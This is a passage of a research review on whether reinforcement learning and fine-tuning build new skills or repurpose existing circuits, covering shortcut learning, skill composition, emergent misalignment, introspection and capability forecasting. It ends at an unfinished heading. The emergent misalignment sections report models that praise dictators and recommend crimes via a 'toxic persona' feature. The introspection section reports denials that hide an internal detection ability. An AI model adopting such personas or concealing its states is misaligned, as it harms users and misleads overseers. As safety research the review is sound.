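Those who think reinforcement learning can add abilities have looked for problems that the base model practically never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project in which prolonged reinforcement learning improved results on letter puzzles that the base model found difficult. It also reports a stronger case of its own, in which a Qwen model with 4 billion weights found no complete solutions in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from a family called Manufactoria-HAS. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them. Because it had failed in all 12,800 earlier attempts,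 its original success rate was probably below 3 / 12,800, or about 0.02%. That rate may still have been above zero, and the model may have found partial solutions.

### Shortcuts the base model never used

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled everything the base model had seen by training a transformer from scratch. It learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time, using rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single target symbol, rewarding it only for ending on the right symbol in the right format.

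The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single-rule steps by about training step 12,500. Most were reused from earlier solutions, so the model had not just been lucky on each problem.

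The base model's score of zero partly reflects the length limit, because it might have solved some of these problems with more room. But one-step shortcuts are a new skill. The researchers found that this skill depended on how the base model had learned the rules. A model that had seen just as many shortening steps as another, but fewer in a row, was much worse at developing shortcuts, so knowing each rule was not enough.

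Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits that the model had to simplify. On four levels of problems too long for step-by-step solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine test circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required, so it had not simply memorised strings. The researchers did not examine the internals of either model, so they cannot say whether the shortcuts run on new internal circuits or on a new arrangement of old ones.

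### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Recombination lies between reusing a skill and building one from nothing. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to isolate it. They gave 25 string operations meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did. One operation removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying both in turn changes "aab" to "ab" and then to "ba". The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each operation separately. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on only some of the operations and tested it on combinations of the others.

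Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on those operations to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to about 15% on combinations of four, although the model had never trained on anything longer than a pair. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs brought almost no improvement on combinations of three.

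For longer combinations, the trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. With five operations, it was 4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. On single operations and pairs, which the starting model could often solve, the gap shrank as usual. A new skill may therefore not show up on benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems.

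The kind of mistake changed too. Before this training, the model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its failures on three operations. Afterwards it never did, and most of its errors came from getting a single operation wrong.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on string pairs raised the share of three-number problems solved from about 17% to 35% in a model that had also learned basic Countdown skills, but a model without those skills failed completely.

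Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown directly. The models went on to handle more numbers and new shapes of expression. They learned balanced shapes, such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), before lopsided ones, and continued to struggle when most of the operations were on the right, as in 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)).

In other experiments, learning the component skills was not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve single arithmetic problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier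 training had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yuan and colleagues' model could already combine operations occasionally. The starting success rate matters because of how the reward works. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

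If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failed attempt is about −0.4, so training favours what the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another, G, adds 3 to the first digit. F followed by G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. All three models learned both operations almost perfectly. Some versions were also given 100 or 300 examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning.

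| Model | Examples of combinations | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 53.3% | 86.8% |

Gemma improved without any examples, apparently because its rare successes gave training enough to build on. Qu checked the 2,000 training problems and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts.

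The parts do not have to exist separately either. Qu also trained versions of the model that learned F alone and saw G only inside combinations. With 300 such examples, reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from less than 1% to between 17% and 40%, even though they could hardly ever perform G by itself beforehand. Either they had learned G in a form that worked only as part of a sequence, or the test of G alone did not elicit it.

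### What favours new formation?

The training data can determine whether a new circuit forms, whatever parts the model already has. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the number of texts processed per training step and the length of those texts predict when induction heads appear. Model size made no difference. Whether the heads form at all depends largely on how often pairs of words recur and how reliably the second word follows the first. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Wang and Murfet (2025) report that they could speed up, delay or prevent induction heads in a model with 3 million weights by changing how much individual tokens counted in training.

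The data that builds a new circuit does not have to arrive at a particular point in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads appeared suddenly. Examples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period of rapid change, and the heads kept developing even when they masked 95% of the examples in that period. The effects of a useful pattern that recurs throughout the data can apparently add up steadily to build a circuit.

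Training also seems more likely to build new machinery when the existing solution is inadequate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to solve equations by working backwards through two to five steps. It solved 38.9% of equations with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on these longer equations raised that figure to 96.0%, but reinforcement learning on the shorter ones, which the model could already solve, lowered it to 25.6%. Training on the longer equations improved an existing method rather than creating a new one, but the results suggest that training puts little pressure on a model to change a method that already earns the reward.

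A complicated circuit is easier to build if its early stages are useful on their own. Muşat's models learned to follow chains only when training also rewarded them for the intermediate links. When training rewarded only the final answer, all 64 models failed on chains of three, no matter how many layers they had.

A little outside help can produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used many attempts per problem to find problems slightly too hard for the model, then had a teacher guide the model on a small number of them. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could reinforce them, and pass@256 improved more consistently than without the teacher.

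## Do behaviours that nobody trained for run on existing parts?

Training sometimes produces behaviours that no example showed and no reward favoured. These are promising places to look for repurposing, because training put no direct pressure on the network to develop circuits for them. Researchers have now studied the mechanisms behind several of these behaviours.

### Broad misconduct from a narrow lesson

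In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. The misalignment rate also depended on the questions, with about 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

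In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active each one became. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

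The most powerful of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. Amplifying a villainous character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also brings out the character's other habits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites evidence that amplifying the character lowers the loss more steeply than learning the narrow fault alone. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, and the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad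 boy" persona. A reward is a single number with no malicious text to imitate, so the model must have got the persona from somewhere else.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) replicated the main results in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. Steering with a single feature raised the rate in one model to 62%, and subtracting a feature from another model lowered it to about 1%. Only a fifth of the selected features caused any misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

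They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them did. This may be because the villain in such pairs speaks as the assistant, though the wording could also explain the difference.

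### Was the persona there first?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of an earlier history. The researchers examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which its developers publish. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the text. They then subtracted the activations for a harmless character from those for the harmful one to get a vector for evil.

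Such persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. These experiments show that a direction for evil behaviour exists long before post-training, but they do not test whether emergent misalignment in the same models uses it.

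Nadaf tested that use in another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected the description of the speaker, not the words of the answer. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four domains, and the sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sets in the model's 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by about

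4 / 5,120 ≈ 0.0008

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations, and in a separate test added them to the original model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) intervened on attention heads instead. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice and selected the five heads in each copy that contributed most to its misalignment direction. They then replaced these heads' outputs with those of the original model's heads on the same text. The studies used different questions and graders, so rates in the table are comparable only within a row.

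| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove persona directions during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf: add persona directions to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads' outputs, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
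| The same, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. If the five heads for each copy were chosen at random from the 368 eligible heads, the expected number common to all three would be 5³ / 368², or about 0.001. All the selected heads were in six neighbouring layers, but even if the random choice were limited to those layers, the expected number would be only about 0.014.

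The copies therefore share components, but the head experiment does not show that the heads still work as they did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed both the heads' weights and the layers that feed into them, so their outputs could differ for either reason. Restoring only the heads' weights, as Gupta and colleagues did for caving, would help to show whether the heads were modified or repurposed.

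Nadaf's result also has limits. Removing the persona directions eliminated the narrow bad advice as well as the broad misalignment, so the intervention may have stopped the model from representing any bad character. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. When Nadaf trained the model on code, the insecure version caused no more misalignment than the educational version, so the original contrast did not replicate at this scale. The directions also came from a model that had already been through post-training, and Nadaf leaves open which stage of training created them.

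### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses its ability to keep different personas apart. It suggests repeating the harmful fine-tuning while training the model to preserve its responses in other personas. If the assistant still became malicious, a shift towards harmful personas would not require that loss.

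Other work questions whether a persona is needed to explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the reliance on interpretability tools and studies how similar the relevant data already are in the base model's representations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both approaches still explain the new behaviour through what the model learned earlier.

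The effect may be less stable than the steering results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but that differences in answer length largely explained this improvement. It also finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Nadaf replies that the length problem lay in the answers generated for the study's recovery phase, not in the data earlier researchers had used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates can change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad effect as contested.

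The malicious behaviour seems unlikely to have come mainly from newly formed circuits. Steering could make GPT-4o malicious before the harmful fine-tuning, so the machinery that turns the persona direction into malicious answers already existed. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for backtracking, where the vector derived from the base model did not make the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning changed when the persona became active, much as a new promoter changed when *E. coli* made its citrate transporter.

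This fits repurposing if we describe the direction's earlier use as producing villains' dialogue in stories. But the toxic persona feature was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) that told the assistant to adopt a persona. If its function was always to produce what a malicious speaker would say, it is better described as a general-purpose component that is now active on ordinary questions.

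### Recognising unfamiliar names

Chat models sometimes decline to answer a question about a person or film because they lack the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that this behaviour depends on features already present in the base model. Google's developers had deliberately included refusals in the chat training data, so only the refusals' dependence on existing features was unexpected.

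The researchers tested the base versions of Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature in sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

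They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. To find general features, they compared each feature's scores across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The resulting "unknown" feature responded, for instance, to the invented player Wilson Brown but not to LeBron James.

They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, and removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. Ten random features served as controls. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, about twice the normal size of the residual stream.

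Unlike many proposed cases of repurposing, this one includes evidence of what the component did before. When the base model completes a factual sentence, some attention heads retrieve information from the entity's name. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for familiar entities, while adding the "known" direction increased it. The directions therefore already helped regulate factual recall.

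Repurposing fits this case best, because a signal that regulated recall now also triggers refusals. If the base model already had a mechanism for declining to answer, chat training may have connected the signal to it, which would be recombination. The signal might also have been general-purpose from the start. Ferrando and colleagues found that it slightly affected the model's answers when asked directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. A fuller test would add the "unknown" direction to the base model in a question-and-answer format and count refusals. If there were none, the link to refusal would probably have come from chat training.

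### Reports of injected concepts

Language models often describe their own internal states, but they could be repeating what people write about minds. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in 2025, tested whether such reports depend on the states they describe. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept such as dust or poetry to the activations.

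A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength, and the standard Claude models gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

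Lindsey suggests that models may notice injected concepts through a mechanism for detecting unusual activations. Models never encounter injected concepts in training, so Lindsey argues that this mechanism must have developed "for some other functional purpose". The experiments did not test that inference, because they measured only what the finished models could do. The base models Lindsey tested could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one.

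In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept on at most 13.9% (both figures are averaged over injection strengths). Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

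Some of these reports are not specific to the model's own state. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to claim that another model had received one as to claim that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, on 29% of trials, it said that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal of detection in another Qwen model's output probabilities, even after the injection had stopped. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, so detecting an anomaly may not amount to introspection.

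### A circuit missing from the base model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the circuit that Google's Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injected thoughts. "Gate" features in later layers normally make the model answer "No" when asked whether it detects one. Injecting a concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers held the top gates at their normal activity despite an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection made the model report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

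The researchers then looked for the circuit in the base model and did not find a working version of it. The main gate's characteristic response was much weaker there, and no single MLP stood out as important for detection, whereas one did in the chat model. The base model also reported detecting an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

Checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, show that the ability appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The previous stage, in which the model imitated example answers, did not produce it. In a smaller experiment, the rate of true reports minus the rate of false ones was +14.4 percentage points after DPO on 5,000 pairs, and −13.5 points after training the model to imitate only the better answers. DPO applied directly to the base model also worked, with a difference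 of +8.4 points.

The gates seem more likely to have been newly formed or modified than repurposed. The evidence carriers may be older, since some look like ordinary concept features, such as one for geological terms that responds when the researchers inject "granite". The circuit could therefore combine old features with a new or strengthened gate. It would also be surprising if training on 5,000 pairs could build the whole circuit from nothing, especially as every type of training data the researchers tried worked to some extent.

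Many of the gates are also active in or just before negative answers to questions, so they probably help the model say "no" in general. It is less clear how they developed. DPO did not reward the model for detecting injections, and detection has no known use in ordinary conversation, so it is more like a spandrel than an exaptation.

The finished model also has more of this ability than it normally shows. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. Post-training therefore seems to have developed the circuit while also training the model to give denials that often hide it.

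## Can repurposed abilities be forecast?

A new ability can surprise evaluators even if most of the parts it depends on improved gradually. Tests usually score whole tasks, such as whether a program runs. While one part is unreliable, or nothing yet connects the parts, the score stays near zero however much the other parts improve. One late change can then make all the parts usable at once. Repurposing and recombination could both cause such a change, since they put working parts to a new use.

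Suppose a task needs ten parts, each of which works with probability p. If the parts fail independently and any one failure ruins the result, then

success = p¹⁰

If p is the success rate on each part, success on the whole task is about 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 improves each part by only nine percentage points but improves the whole task by 55.

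Now suppose that the parts work but the model rarely calls on all of them together. If it does so with probability c, then

success = c × p¹⁰

| Reliability of each part (p) | Success if always called together (c = 1) | Success if called together 1 time in 20 (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 4.5% |

Evaluators who tested each part separately would notice a rise in p and could expect success on the whole task to follow. They would miss a rise in c, because the parts would score 99% before and after. Repeated sampling would be more useful in that case, since a model that succeeds 4.5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

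A rise in c could come from recombination. A rise in p can produce just as steep a curve without any part changing its role, so a sudden improvement doesn't by itself show that a network has repurposed anything. The calculation also leaves out error correction. If a model learned to detect and correct half of each part's failures, a part that works 80% of the time would in effect work 90%, and success on the whole task would rise from 11% to 35% without any improvement in the original ten parts.

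Language models sometimes have the skills a task requires but don't use them together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success on combined tasks depends crucially on recognising that the task is a combination and matching each skill to the right step. Yuan and colleagues' string experiments are consistent with this, since their model often ignored the combination at first.

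Many combinations of skills might become available at about the same time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats skills as points in a random network, where a large connected group forms once the average skill has more than one link. With 1,000 skills, there are only small clusters at an average of 0.8 links per skill, but at 1.2 links one cluster contains about 31% of the skills. Real skills are unlikely to link up at random, so the model shows only how an abrupt change could happen.

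### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller language models and appear in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent, and researchers have argued about them since. One example was modular arithmetic, the clock-face sums described earlier. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), smaller models seemed unable to do it, but accuracy began to rise suddenly once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations.

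In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be an effect of the choice of measure. If an answer is ten tokens long and only an exact match counts, the score behaves like p¹⁰, where p is the chance of getting each token right. On a measure that gives credit for each correct token, or for the probability the model assigns to it, the same models can improve smoothly.

This explains only some of the jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found abrupt improvement on two standard question-answering tests when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They also point out that the measure people care about is often discontinuous. For example, a developer who needs working software gains little from learning that a broken program had 95% of its tokens right.

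Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters: models that could do the longer sums and models that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on chance. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so thresholds in the scoring had not created them.

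They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, using different random values each time, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all copies scored about 25% or higher. Much of this jump came from learning the format, so it is a poor measure of how much the models knew.

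Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, but at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

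Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the checkpoint just before it. They copied the attention patterns of 16 selected attention heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Most of the ability appeared in the earlier checkpoint, so the rest of the network could already use those patterns. Between the two checkpoints, two of the heads involved in repetition went from spreading their attention almost evenly over the text to attending to the previous token or to the token that the model should copy. The ability's abrupt appearance here seems to come from heads forming or changing, not from the reuse of old heads.

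*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence indicates that some jumps disappear under a better measure, while others are real for a particular training run but would come at a different model size or time in another run.

The word "emergence" also covers several claims. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes between sharp improvement, abilities that nobody specifically trained for, and the formation of an internal model of the world. The dispute has mostly been about sharp improvement, but repurposing has more to do with untrained abilities. An ability can develop gradually or appear abruptly whether or not developers deliberately trained for it.

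### Forecasts from weaker models

Developers can predict a larger model's loss quite accurately by extrapolating from smaller ones. This often fails for a particular skill because the small models may all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Forecasters therefore look for ways to get weak models to show some of the skill.

Snell and colleagues did this with fine-tuning. They represented performance on a task as

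performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A and B set the slope and the starting level. Fine-tuning a model on the task raises E, so weaker models show the ability, and more examples raise it further. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve

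E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss, measured in nats, at which models would succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against larger models from the same family, and it was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four tests.

The method worked only a short way ahead. It gave accurate predictions from models trained with a fraction of the computation at which the ability first appeared, about a quarter for school maths (GSM8K) and a broad knowledge test, and about half for common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 series would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

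They do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have made anyway, or it might bring out something the model could already do. The forecast would depend on finding existing parts only in the second case. They also suspect that fine-tuning will be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, the tasks for which a forecast of recombination would be most useful.

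van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the weights alone and make the test easier instead. In one version they show the model part of a worked solution, and in another they show all of it with some of the words hidden. The ten-part calculation suggests why this helps. If each part works half the time, a model succeeds about 0.1% of the time without help. A hint that completes five of the parts raises that to about 3%, which is enough to measure and to compare between models.

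The researchers test each small model with different amounts of help, then fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and S is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, this hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard forecast. With only the two smallest models of one family, the standard method predicted nearly 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by three points.

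A third version lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. This method used models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The forecast was within three points of the true score of 25.9%, while the standard forecast was 13 points too low. These results relied on averaging several training runs for most sizes. With a single run at each size, the mean error for this family rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as one might expect if chance affects when models acquire skills.

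Forecasters can also ask which base models will do well after post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) addresses this for coding agents, which edit software over many steps. Many base models can't reliably write the commands that operate the tools, so they fail the whole task regardless of their other skills. The researchers therefore used successful attempts by post-trained agents to test the base models. Across ten pairs of base and post-trained models, all three versions of the method produced rankings of the base models that closely matched the post-trained models' scores. However, the rankings don't predict how high the best model will score, and the method requires that some agent has already succeeded at the task.

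All these forecasts start from a task that someone has already chosen, usually one with known solutions. They can indicate that a model will soon solve competition problems, but they can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test.

### Warnings from component skills and from inside the network

A forecast based on a model's parts might cover a wider range of tasks, because the same few skills can combine in many ways. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form, and 38 combinations, such as doing that and then writing the result in capitals. They followed nine language models of 410 million to 13 billion weights through pretraining.

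The models learned the skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. They usually learned combined tasks after the component tasks. The order was similar only when success meant reaching a fixed level of accuracy, not a share of each model's eventual best.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change over training without using that task's scores. They compared the model's activations on that task with its activations on the other tasks, then combined the other tasks' learning curves, giving more weight to tasks with more similar activations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

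This is closer to filling in a missing curve than to forecasting. The estimate for each training step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step, and the activations come only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the method requires a model that can do the combined task at some point. The researchers also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed, which in practice were combinations that included reversing a word. The models usually scored zero on these throughout. A forecaster would particularly want to know about such cases, since they show that models don't become able to do every combination.

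Overall trends in performance may hide differences between the underlying skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) explained scores on many benchmarks with four skills and found that these improve at different rates as models grow. If a new ability needs all four, the slowest to improve could determine when it appears.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a network's internal structure to forecast an ability before it appeared. Induction heads depend on an earlier previous-token head, so Howe treated the appearance of that head as a warning that induction would follow. In 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language, the warning came a median of 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. The order in which the models developed the previous-token head almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed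 induction. The training loss gave nearly the same order, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

Howe then applied the same rule to new training runs with a wider network or a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. The interval was a fixed number of steps, which fails if training becomes faster or slower, so Howe replaced it with a ratio. Across 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the warning step, and the ratio also held in all five runs of a further test with a new learning rate.

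Howe's most important result for repurposing came from an experiment designed to make the rule fail. Howe trained ten networks on an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself but induction could not be learned. All ten still developed the previous-token head, so the rule wrongly predicted induction every time. Similarly, someone who inspects a network for parts that could serve a new ability may find them and still be wrong to expect the ability.

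Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in the network's ability to copy repeated text. The combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the networks that could learn induction, and no false alarms in the ten that could not. This works because researchers know how induction heads form. For most abilities, they do not know which part forms first. The experiments also cover only one ability, in very small models.

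Other internal signals appear early but are harder to interpret. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from a network's activations. For all eight tasks, the classifier succeeded at checkpoints where the network could not yet produce the answer. The classifier may compute part of the answer itself, so its success shows that the activations contain relevant information but not that the network can use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that information becomes readable long before changing it affects the output, and that changing it has no effect on the output at most of the model sizes and checkpoints tested. Treating every readable signal as a sign of an approaching ability would therefore produce many false alarms.

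### Two surprises of 2026

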